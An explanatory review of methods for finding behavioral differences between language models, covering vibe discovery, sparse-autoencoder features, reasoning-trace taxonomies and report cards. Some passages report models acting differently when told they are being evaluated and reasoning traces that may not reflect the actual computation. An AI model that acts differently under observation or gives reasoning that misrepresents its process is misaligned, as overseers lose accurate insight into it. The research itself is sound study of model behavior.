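| Math | 76% | 97% | 74% | 73% |
| Photo captions | 80% | 99% | 79% | 89% |

For math and summaries, recognizing the model would account for essentially all of the accuracy, so these results give little reason to think that the judges cared about headings or introductions. On captions and on Chatbot Arena as a whole, the vibes did clearly better than recognition alone, so they carry some information about why a particular answer beat another.

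A vibe that predicts which answer users prefer may not be the reason they prefer it. Dunlap and colleagues point out that users may prefer an answer because it is accurate, while its accuracy also makes it seem more engaging. The type of prompt can create a similar misleading correlation. Llama won 57% of contests on writing and chat prompts but only 44% on STEM prompts. Jokes are more natural in casual conversation, so a joke from Llama is partly a sign of the kind of prompt on which Llama tends to win anyway. Vibes also overlap. If friendly answers usually contain more formatting, the regression can't easily separate the effect of friendliness from that of formatting.

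Researchers can adjust for some of this, but only for influences that someone has measured. The math comparison used only problems that both models had solved, which rules out correctness of the final answer as an explanation. Dunlap's dissertation also covers VisionArena, a collection of 230,000 conversations in which users showed images to chat models and many voted on the answers. Adjusting the resulting ranking for style lowered Reka Flash and Llava 1.6 in most categories, and raised Claude 3 Haiku.

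The direct test would be to change one trait and keep the rest of the answer the same, for example by removing the jokes from Llama's answers and having people vote again. Dunlap and colleagues leave such tests to future work. The distinction matters to developers because if users liked Llama for answering sensitive questions, training another model to tell more jokes would not make that model more popular.

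### Describing each pair separately

VibeCheck's describer reads only 60 prompts over three rounds, and the merging step favors differences that recur. For the Gemini revisions, Kempf and colleagues instead had a describer take notes on every pair separately, then used software to look for repetition in the notes.

Each note names the model that shows a trait more strongly. Before clustering the notes, the software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder and keeps a record of the original names. Without this step, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" could end up in different clusters, although both are about verbosity.

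Two standard techniques then shorten each note's embedding to 30 numbers, which makes clustering easier. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds regions where many notes lie close together. Unlike k-means, it does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it can leave isolated notes out of every cluster, so a remark about a single answer need not become part of a general statement.

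After a language model condenses each cluster into a statement, the software restores the models' names and counts how many notes refer to each model. If 30 of 40 notes about brevity refer to model A, the statement becomes "model A provides shorter answers". If neither model accounts for at least 65% of the notes, the software discards the cluster.

The 65% rule works better for large clusters than for small ones. If two models don't differ on a trait, each note is like a coin toss. A cluster of ten such notes would pass the rule about a third of the time, and a cluster of 40 about 8% of the time. This is one reason Kempf and colleagues also have a judge check each statement against the pairs that produced it, and then against new ones. To save money, their judge handles up to ten statements at once and sees each pair in only one order, chosen at random. Random order prevents a judge's preference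 for the first answer from consistently favoring one model. Unlike VibeCheck's double check, however, it doesn't reveal which verdicts depend on the order.

The rule can also discard real differences. Suppose model A writes longer answers to coding questions and model B writes longer answers to personal ones. Over a mixed set of prompts, the notes about length might split evenly, and the rule would then discard the cluster. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that could detect this difference, because it treats each context separately. For each context, a describer reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a single statement, which the researchers then test statistically on other prompts from the same context. However, each statement again depends on a small sample.

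Other versions don't need pairs. In *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a language model reads each transcript in pieces (the user's messages, the chat model's written reasoning and its responses) and lists 10 to 20 notable features of each piece. Software then clusters the features of each kind of piece separately, which can show which kinds of request tend to go with which kinds of response. But because the language model sees only one piece at a time, it may miss that a response ignores what the user asked for.

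StringSight, an open-source tool documented on Dunlap's website, can compare two models' answers side by side or list the traits of each answer alone. It clusters the results with HDBSCAN, then calculates which traits are more common in which model, with confidence intervals and significance tests. Users can also supply their own scores, such as whether each answer was correct, and see which traits are associated with low scores. These associations have the same weakness as VibeCheck's association between humor and votes, so they may not explain "why your model is failing", despite the documentation's claim. For example, long answers may score badly because hard questions produce both long answers and mistakes.

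Someone who already knows which traits matter can skip the discovery step. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a tool for measuring traits of tone and style, and reports that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT used more bold text and emojis than the version OpenAI sold to developers. A description of GPT-4o based on one version may therefore be wrong for the other.

Descriptions also go out of date. VibeCheck's published results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and Kempf and colleagues' comparison of Gemini revisions dates from the 2.5 generation. Desai and colleagues' style notes cover models from 2026, but they describe single texts rather than comparing two models' answers to the same prompt.

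## Finding differences with interpretable features of the text

VibeCheck and similar methods depend on a describer noticing a trait as it reads. Software can instead check every response for tens of thousands of traits and count how often each occurs, so that a language model only has to describe the biggest differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

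### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which also reflects the tokens before it. These numbers are hard to interpret one by one, because a concept is usually spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a longer one that is easier to read, and then tries to recover the original:

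encoder: a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the model's list for one token, a is the longer list, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the numbers in W and b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. The function σ sets low values to zero. The network is called "sparse" because training also limits how many entries of a can be above zero for any token. Because of this limit, each entry tends to stand for something that recurs in text, such as mentions of dogs, whereas without it the network could reconstruct x from entries that mean nothing separately. Each entry is called a *feature*, and it "fires" on a token when its value is above zero.

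Training produces features without labels. To label one, a language model reads ten passages where the feature fires and ten where it doesn't, then writes a short phrase for what sets the first ten apart. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common check on such labels, in which a language model uses only the label to predict where the feature will fire in a new text.

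Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features that Goodfire had trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is only the *reader*, processing finished text that can come from any model or from a person. If a feature fires on an answer by Grok-4, that is evidence about the answer, not about Grok-4's internal activity. The method therefore works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret. Crosscoders, the subject of *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), instead learn a shared set of features from the internal activity of two models, which requires access to both.

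### From features to difference statements

To compare two models, the software records each feature's highest activation in each response. It then calculates the share of each model's responses in which the feature fires at all, and subtracts one share from the other. Suppose models A and B answer the same four prompts, and the autoencoder has only three features.

| Prompt | Offers more help: A | B | Table symbols: A | B | Cooking: A | B |
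|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of responses | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Model A offers further help in 75% of its responses and model B in 25%, a difference of 50 percentage points. Model B leads by 50 points on table symbols. The cooking feature has the highest activations in the table but doesn't separate the models, because both mention food only in response to prompt 2. The software counts only whether a feature fires, so an activation of 0.8 counts as much as one of 3.1. When it compares a model with several others, it subtracts the highest share among the others. If a third model offered further help in half of its responses, model A's lead would shrink to 25 points.

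On real data, the researchers take the features with the largest differences, up to 200 of them, and ignore any difference below 3 points. The existing labels came from other conversations, so Gemini 2.5 Flash writes new ones based on the responses being compared. It then condenses overlapping features into at most ten statements about how the responses differ, and a judge checks every response against each statement.

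### What the features found

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others, and chatbot responses with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones. GPT-5 then scored how well the labels of the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for a miss. Average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. One top feature for the casual tone was about slang and informal speech, which is a match, while one for the imaginative tone was about groups gathering to share stories, which scored 0. When the researchers instead showed GPT-5 both collections directly and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. Features therefore have no clear advantage when there is one obvious difference to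 find.

They then compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 ended with an open offer of further help 46 points more often than GPT-5, which had the next-highest rate. It also asked for missing context more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking how many "have left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before that, answered several possible readings and offered to try again. The paper's summary puts Grok-4's lead in clarifying ambiguities at 20 points, but the full results give 45.6 points for asking for context. The two results near 20 points are for disclaimers and for admitting to having misunderstood the user.

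A describer that didn't use features found some of the same habits. The researchers clustered its notes on each prompt's responses, much as Kempf and colleagues did. The table shows each model's lead over the next-highest model, in percentage points.

| Model | Statement from features | Lead | Similar statement from clustered notes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Ends with an open offer of help | 46.3 | Ends by inviting further interaction | 46.1 |
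| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables | 38.1 | Uses tables extensively | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens by agreeing to help, as in "Of course!" | 50.9 | Opens with engaging or appreciative remarks | 13.1 |

On average, statements from features identified larger differences. One reason may be that they are more specific. In the Gemini row, "Of course!" is a narrow, recognizable habit, while many models open with something engaging. But statements from features don't cover every difference. None of them mentions that GPT-OSS-120B often adds a "TL;DR" summary, which the clustered notes showed with a lead of 16.8 points. In a separate direct comparison, Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate.

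The method can also compare one model under different instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave structured, step-by-step solutions to coding problems 22 points more often when its instructions included "[You are being evaluated]". A note about being deployed in production also made step-by-step breakdowns 18 points more common, so much of the effect may come from adding any note of this kind rather than from the model reacting to being tested.

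Using features also took fewer tokens. Comparing each of three models with the nine others took 3.5 million tokens with features, against 25.3 million and 27.5 million for two methods that used only language models. In comparisons between two sets of responses, using features saved only about half the tokens. The saving grows with the number of models because the software can reuse a response's features in every comparison, while a describer must read the response again each time. Jiang and colleagues summarize the reduction as 2- to 8-fold, counting only the tokens used to generate the statements.

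### Trends over time and links between prompts and responses

Researchers can also use these counts to track how a company's models change. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and kept only features that became more common with every release. Nuanced explanations that acknowledge trade-offs became more frequent, while personalized offers to follow up appeared with GPT-4.1. If there were no trend, a feature's five shares, if all different, would still rise in order by chance one time in 120, so hundreds of features could pass this filter. The researchers guarded against this by starting with the largest increases and having a judge check the resulting statements. The filter also excludes any feature that peaked in GPT-4o and then declined.

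Some habits appear only with certain prompts. To find them, the researchers looked for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occur together more often than chance would predict. Their measure is *normalized pointwise mutual information*:

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

p(i) and p(j) are the shares of conversations containing each feature, and p(i, j) is the share containing both. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for role-play, 5% of responses describe objects as if they were alive, and 4% of conversations have both. If the two features were independent, 0.25% of conversations would have both, so NPMI is ln(16) / −ln(0.04), or 0.86. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means the two features always occur together.

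About 70 pairs of features became more strongly associated over the five OpenAI models. The researchers picked one pair, role-play and living objects, largely because it interested them, then tested it on 185 new role-play prompts. Each newer model portrayed objects as alive more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

The researchers also used this approach on the training data of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were associated with a feature for "hope" in the example responses, many of which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to repeat the phrase, most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even when the problem was about coding. A language model searching the same data missed the pattern. In tests with planted associations, its findings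 also changed when the researchers reshuffled the texts.

### Grouping text by a chosen property

Ordinary embeddings usually group texts by topic, even when a researcher wants to group them by something else. With labeled features, the researcher can ignore the irrelevant ones. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 written solutions to school math problems and kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". They measured the similarity of two solutions as the number of features that fire in both, divided by the number that fire in at least one. If features 1, 2 and 3 fire in one solution and features 2, 3 and 4 in another, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar solutions.

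Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting objects. The filtered features instead separated solutions that use "first" and "then", solutions that use "so" and "since", and solutions that go straight to the calculation. To test these groups, a language model read only their descriptions and assigned each solution to one of them. It assigned between 55% and 75% of each group's solutions to the correct group, compared with 33% for guessing. The same method worked less well when the researchers grouped film descriptions by how they portray characters. Accuracy for those five groups ranged from 17% to 71%, compared with 20% for guessing.

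### Contexts where one model predicts text better

Features can also help compare how well two models predict text that neither wrote. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for contexts where one model gives the actual next word a higher probability than another does. It uses about 80 million words from websites, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

For each word, an older language model called Longformer produces an embedding of 768 numbers that reflects the word and its context. The researchers append the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word, for a total of 770 numbers. If a model splits the word into several tokens, they multiply the tokens' probabilities. Two numbers would have little influence among 770, so the researchers scale up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the list's total magnitude. When they tried 90%, three-fifths of the features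 never activated.

They then train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these lists, allowing an average of 50 features per word. For each feature, they collect the words on which it fires most strongly, up to 50. They keep the feature only if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each group of words and checks the label, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels by hand.

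| Models compared | Context | Better model | Median gap in probability | Share of words where it was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Library credits in digitized documents | Original | 0.95 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | "Were" in hypotheticals, usually after "if you" | Chat | 0.14 | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Exclamation marks after emotional statements | Chat | 0.10 | 86% |
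| Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B | Opening quotation marks after two tabs | Llama | 0.66 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B | The spelling "wich" near the signature of Petroleum V. Nasby | OLMo | 0.89 | 100% |

Averages hide many of these differences. The usual average is *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each word is, on average, about as hard as guessing among 10 equally likely options. The original Llama had a perplexity of 9.9 and the chat version 13.9, so the original was better overall, but the chat version was better on 17 of the 26 features. Llama and OLMo had almost the same perplexity but differed on more features than any other kind of pair. Many of those features are trivial or repetitive. For example, 18 of the 29 features on which Llama 2 7B did better than OLMo 2 7B involve tabs. Others may reflect memory of particular documents. Nasby was a fictional letter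 writer in nineteenth-century American satire, and a model that predicts his misspellings was probably trained on his letters.

A model can be better at predicting a kind of text without producing it more often, because how often it writes something depends on both how often it reaches the right context and the probability it gives the words there. Suppose 1% of model A's sentences are emotional statements, and it gives an exclamation mark a probability of 0.5 after each one. Then 0.5% of its sentences are emotional statements that end in an exclamation mark. If 10% of model B's sentences are emotional statements and it gives the mark a probability of 0.3, the share is 3%. BehaviorBox would report that model A is better in this context, although model B uses six times as many of these exclamation marks.

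Tjuatja and Neubig tested how often the model that predicts a string better also produces it more. They picked eight strings from their features, such as tabs and commas, and counted them in 500 texts each from Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B, generated without a prompt. For six of the eight, the model that predicted the string better also produced it significantly more often. One exception was "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which did not occur in these samples. In a larger set of 5,000 texts, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did. These results support using BehaviorBox to suggest differences in behavior, but they come from unprompted text and mostly concern punctuation and spacing, so they may not apply to a chatbot's answers.

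### When features mislead

A label can be wrong even when the count behind it is right. The vision model LLaVA-NeXt sometimes inserts the word "nobody" or "everybody" where it makes no sense, as in a refusal that ends "nobody likes a dirty talker". The full results of Jiang and colleagues include the statement that LLaVA-NeXt appeals to common knowledge and implies consensus. This statement probably mistakes the same glitch for a style of argument.

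Features also miss text that fits their labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those on which a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on them too. Among 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. People rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, so badly written passages don't explain most of the misses. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't fire because a narrower one such as "algebra" fires instead. If model A writes about algebra and model B about geometry, a comparison using the "math" feature could then wrongly indicate that only model B writes about math.

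The language a text is written in can have a similar effect. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) found that features labeled by meaning missed Serbian translations of sentences up to four times as often as they missed English paraphrases. If one model answers Serbian users in Serbian and another answers them in English, a feature could fire less often on the first model's answers even when both models express the same ideas.

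Some traits have no usable feature. Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for harmful behavior and may explain why only 61,521 of the 65,536 features have labels. Smaller autoencoders miss more traits. One with about 16,000 features had none labeled "Croatian" or "Slavic" and could not detect a planted set of Croatian texts full of emojis.

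Long texts are another problem, because Goodfire's service accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a different autoencoder on records of the strategy game Diplomacy. These records run to about 50,000 tokens, so the researchers split them into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. No piece could contain both a promise and its betrayal 10,000 tokens later. Single features were also often too narrow to be informative. Only 45% of the individual features they tested helped language models tell games played early in training from later ones, compared with 90% of groups of similar features.

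Response length can also distort the comparison. A feature counts as present in a response if it fires on any token, so a longer response gives it more chances to fire. In an experiment by Kempf and colleagues, a model trained on risky financial advice averaged 68 tokens per response, while the original averaged 496. If a feature fired at random on one token in 1,000, it would appear in about 7% of the short responses and 39% of the long ones. The original model would then seem to show the trait far more often, even though the rate per token is the same for both models. In the experiment, the describer reported the difference in length, but the feature-based method did not.

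Finally, statements from features often name words or symbols instead of the behavior behind them. For the same fine-tuned model, the describer's statement was about advice that is "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while a statement from features was about more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful acts. The feature may fire on the connecting words, but a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know about the advice. The developer does need the exact words when the difference is a stray phrase, such as Tulu 3's "I hope it is correct".

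## Comparing how reasoning models work through a problem

Two reasoning models can reach the same answer in different ways, so their written working, called a *reasoning trace*, can show differences that the answers don't. But traces are long, averaging 16,000 tokens among those that Chen and colleagues collected on AIME, a set of competition math problems. Their describer, Llama 3.3 70B, can take in 128,000 tokens at once, enough for about four pairs of traces, so VibeCheck's batches of five pairs would not fit.

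Many researchers avoid this problem by using a fixed list of behaviors. A language model labels each trace separately, so length matters less. One widely used list consists of checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) takes its categories from a theory of how people solve math problems and applies them to 410,991 sentences from 15 models. But a fixed list can't reveal habits that nobody thought to include.

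### Building a list from one pair at a time

Chen and colleagues' method, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), starts with an empty list of features. The describer receives two models' traces on one question, each labeled with its model's codename, and names the features that distinguish them. It then annotates more traces with these features, and a logistic regression learns to predict the source model from the annotations. The loop resembles VibeCheck's, but the describer compares only one pair of traces at a time.

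The annotations record either *presence*, which is whether a feature occurs in a trace at all, or *frequency*, which is how often it occurs. To record frequency, the describer must label the trace sentence by sentence.

| Trace | Rechecks a result | Switches hypothesis | Presence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from model A | once | 4 times | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| 2, from model B | 3 times | once | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

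Presence can't separate these traces, but frequency can. Suppose the regression has learned the score 0.8 × switches − 0.5 × rechecks, and converts it into a probability that model A wrote the trace:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Trace 1 scores 2.7, which means a 94% chance that it came from model A, and trace 2 scores −0.7, which means a 33% chance. The regression therefore guesses model A for trace 1 and model B for trace 2, and both guesses are right. A third trace, from model B, has one recheck and three switches. It scores 1.9, so the regression gives model A an 87% chance and guesses wrong.

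A wrong guess suggests that the list is missing a feature. The describer rereads the misclassified pair, this time with the codenames, and proposes new features, such as "checks the answer's format". It annotates 40 more pairs with the longer list, and the regression trains again. Older traces lack values for the new features, so the software enters 0 for presence and estimates frequency from similar traces. The process stops when the list has not changed for 20 consecutive iterations, or when the number of samples reaches twice the size of the training set.

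LOT only adds features, and it stops adding them once it can tell the models apart. If two models differ in ten ways and three are enough to identify them, the other seven may never appear on its list. The list can also vary with the random seed.

### Telling twelve models apart

The 12 models are all open-weight, and most have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Their traces come from five datasets: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-500 and AIME (math), and CRUXEval and part of LiveCodeBench (predicting what code does). Chen and colleagues always compared two models at a time, so guessing would be right half the time.

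LOT identified the source in 80 to 100% of cases when the models differed substantially in size, ancestry or specialty. For example, it separated the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest, Qwen3-32B, with at least 80% accuracy on every dataset. Accuracy fell as the sizes got closer, and it was generally lower for models built on the same base, though this varied by dataset. Using frequencies, LOT told AceReason-Nemotron-14B apart from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model it was trained from, only 65% of the time on MATH-500 but 90% of the time on GPQA. Some of this variation is noise, especially on AIME, where the test set has only 15 questions. Guessing would get at least ten of them (67%) right about 15% of the time.

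In the comparisons between Qwen3 sizes, LOT was on average 23.8 points more accurate than *few-shot prompting*, in which the describer sees a few labeled examples and guesses directly. It was 19.6 points more accurate than *verbalized machine learning*, in which a language model reads a batch of traces and writes classification rules in words, and 11.7 points more accurate than the four-behavior list. Chen and colleagues also published full results for AceReason against five other models. The averages over all five datasets show where LOT's advantage comes from.

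| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verbalized machine learning | 51% |
| Few-shot prompting with one example pair | 58% |
| Four-behavior list, presence | 60% |
| LOT, presence | 72% |
| Four-behavior list, frequency | 77% |
| LOT, frequency | 85% |

Counting how often each behavior occurs matters more here than having an open list of behaviors. Counts of the four old behaviors beat LOT's features when those features were recorded only as present or absent. Reasoning models apparently share many behaviors on hard problems and differ in how often they use them.

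### What the descriptions contain

The open list is more useful for identifying the differences. According to the describer, Qwen3-32B recalls relevant knowledge on GPQA more reliably than smaller Qwen3 models and checks whether a method suits the problem. The smaller models often repeat themselves, for example by restating several times that the net field inside a conductor is zero. They also switch between hypotheses without settling on one.

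Other habits reflect training. Seed-Coder-8B, whose reasoning training used only coding data, tried to solve 20% of the MATH-500 problems by writing a Python function. Qwen3-8B reasoned with code on 2%, all of which contained code for a diagram. On CRUXEval, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer had the required format, but it was no more accurate than AceReason. Chen and colleagues suggest it does this because a model in training receives a reward only if software can extract its answer.

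The describer's names for these features can mislead. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which handle only text, rewrite a compound's name as a structural formula, but the describer reported that they "visualize" molecules.

Features about mistakes need more caution, because the describer has to recognize the mistake. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) presents a tool that labels the steps of a trace, diagnoses errors and writes a profile of the model. The paper tests the diagnosis on traces in which GPT-5.4 had planted errors. The tool found 48% of the logical errors with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as describer and 26% with Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3's claims that small models apply the wrong theory are probably less reliable than its claims that a model writes Python, though the paper did not test Llama 3.3.

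Fixed lists remain common in 2026, and they can hide what LOT makes visible. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorts reasoning steps into six levels of thinking borrowed from education research. Llama 3.3 labels the steps, and its labels agree closely with those of two people (kappa about 0.91). For Phi-4-Reasoning, 28% of steps were labeled "remembering", compared with 9 to 14% for six other models, and the share rose sharply near the end of its traces. "Remembering" covers restating the question as well as recalling facts, so the high share doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on recalled facts. The closely related Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus quotes the formatting instructions back to itself just before answering, and the late rise in Phi-4-Reasoning's "remembering" may reflect the same habit. Phi-4-Reasoning's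 detailed default system prompt may also have contributed.

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) derived categories of reasoning moves from the wording of models' traces. They collected three-word openings that recur across 44,662 traces from 12 models, such as "let me verify", and clustered them by meaning. This produced seven kinds of move, including backtracking ("wait, no") and hypothesizing ("alternatively, perhaps"), and all 12 models used all seven. A classifier identified the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and it most often confused related models. However, the classifier used 8,000 phrase-based features as well as the seven moves, so the moves alone may identify models less well.

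### Editing the small models' reasoning

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these habits affect accuracy. For each feature that distinguished a smaller Qwen3 model from Qwen3-32B on GPQA, they calculated an *odds ratio*:

odds ratio = (right / wrong answers with the feature) / (right / wrong answers without it)

If a model gets 20 problems right and 20 wrong when its reasoning has a feature, and 25 right and 75 wrong when it doesn't, the odds ratio is 1 / (1/3), or 3. For Qwen3-1.7B, checking a solution against the answer options had a ratio of 2.78. Qwen3-32B did this about three times as often. Most features that were more common in the large model had ratios above 1 in the small models, while features more common in the small models tended to have ratios near or below 1.

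Most of the small models did not follow instructions to reason differently. When Chen and colleagues asked them to begin their reasoning with "I am a large language model", only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so in slightly more than half of cases. Several put the sentence at the start of the final answer instead.

So the researchers edited the traces:

1. The small model summarized its own trace, paragraph by paragraph, as a list of steps. The full trace was sometimes too long to edit directly.
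2. It added or removed steps, following a list of behaviors to encourage (odds ratio above 1) and to avoid (below 1).
3. It expanded the edited steps one by one into a full trace.
4. It answered the question with the new trace in place of its original reasoning.

Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3 to 5.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, 4B and 8B, averaged over ten runs. As a control, the researchers also expanded unedited summaries, and the edited versions did significantly better. Summarizing and expanding hurt Qwen3-1.7B so much that even its edited traces did worse than the originals, though they still beat the unedited expansions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor instruction-following.

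The paper describes the edits as moving small models toward the largest model's style, but the instructions followed the odds ratios. The two usually agree, but writing out molecular structures is an exception. Qwen3-32B did it more often than Qwen3-8B, yet in both models it was more common in wrong answers.

### Whether the habits cause the better answers

The control shows that rewriting alone did not produce the gain. It doesn't establish that the habits did, because editing also gives the model another chance to work on the problem. A new step such as "check whether this law applies here" may bring in a fact that the first attempt lacked. A stricter control would allow equally extensive edits toward randomly chosen habits. The researchers also chose the habits and measured the gain on the same benchmark, so the same edits may help less on other benchmarks.

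*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did include random strategies for comparison. Its method has a language model propose contrasting pairs of strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up, and clusters 4,057 of them into six dimensions. Prompting models to use the strategies that most often went with correct answers raised GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 72.7% to 79.1%. But the researchers retried only the questions the models had got wrong, so the score could not fall. Guessing among the four options on those questions would have raised it to about 79.5%. The comparison with random strategies is therefore more informative than the gain. It is also unclear how closely the models followed the prompts, because the models in Chen and colleagues' study often ignored instructions about their reasoning.

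Like StringSight's associations, odds ratios can mislead when questions differ in difficulty. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found that, across eight language models, traces that expressed uncertainty were right 14 percentage points less often than those that didn't. The gap disappeared when they compared traces for the same question, using eight per question from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. In that comparison, traces with self-correction were right 27 points more often than those without it. In the paper's strongest result, traces with well-calibrated confidence were right 99.6% of the time and other traces 20%. This result is less convincing because the judge had seen the correct answer when it labeled the traces, so the label may partly reflect whether the answer was right.

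The value of a reasoning habit may also depend on how hard the problem is. *ReasonOps* found that on easy problems, the ratio of moves that press ahead, such as drawing an inference, to moves that express doubt was much higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones. On hard problems, this ratio did not predict correctness. Decisiveness may therefore be a sign that a problem is easy rather than a cause of correct answers, so training a model to sound more decisive might not make it more accurate.

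### Whether the trace reflects the computation

A reasoning trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, even if editing the trace changes that answer. A model can reach an answer internally well before its trace shows one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from a model's internal activity. They compared the probe with a language model that read the trace so far and reported whether the trace had reached an answer.

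On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, both began near chance and improved gradually, at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1 but with a remaining gap for GPT-OSS-120B. The GPQA-Diamond result is encouraging for Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used GPQA. On easy questions, however, a description of the traces may largely describe reasoning written after the model has already reached its answer. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted strongly, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

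Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how individual reasoning steps affect a model's final answer. They cut a trace before and after each step, had the model continue 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the step "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect. A later step that questioned the coordinates of point A raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces could only partly identify which steps mattered, and even after special training they did poorly on traces that ended in correct answers.

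The same measurements suggest that the large model's tidy style may come partly from greater knowledge. Du and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 8B with thinking mode off. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 25% to 39%, which accounted for most of the larger models' advantage. A model that can already solve a problem has less need to reason in circles or switch theories. If this explains some of the habits in LOT's lists, copying them would help a small model only as far as it has the knowledge to use them.

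## Writing a report card for one model

A report card covers one model, for readers who have already chosen it and want to know what to trust it with. Comparisons with other models are of limited use to them. Yang and colleagues developed a method for writing report cards and three ways of testing them.

### What a card contains

Each card has about ten entries, each with a short title and a few sentences. According to the entry "Electromagnetic Theory Understanding" on Llama-3-70B's physics card, the model knows how electric fields behave but makes "significant errors in understanding the motion of charged particles in magnetic fields".

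Cards can cover a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. One describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responds when asked to consent to changes that would make it less helpful, harmless or honest. According to the card, the model "consistently demonstrates unwavering commitment to its ethical principles" and often explains its refusals. The paper lists the version number of the older Claude 3 Sonnet, so the card may describe that model instead.

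A report card describes the kinds of problem a model gets wrong and the mistakes it makes. In a *model card*, by contrast, developers document a model's key details and intended use. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, with fields for languages, benchmarks and scores. A document in this format might give a model's score on the AIME math problems as 25% rather than describe its mistakes.

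### Building the card in rounds

The method is called PRESS, short for Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization. It works as follows:

1. The describer reads a "quiz" of eight questions, with the model's answers and any reference answers. It writes a temporary summary under a list of subtopics, and can propose one to three new ones.
2. If the temporary summary and the existing card together stay within a length limit, the software joins them.
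3. If they exceed the limit, the describer merges them into one text, keeping the subtopic titles and combining the details.
4. The process repeats with another quiz, for five rounds in total.

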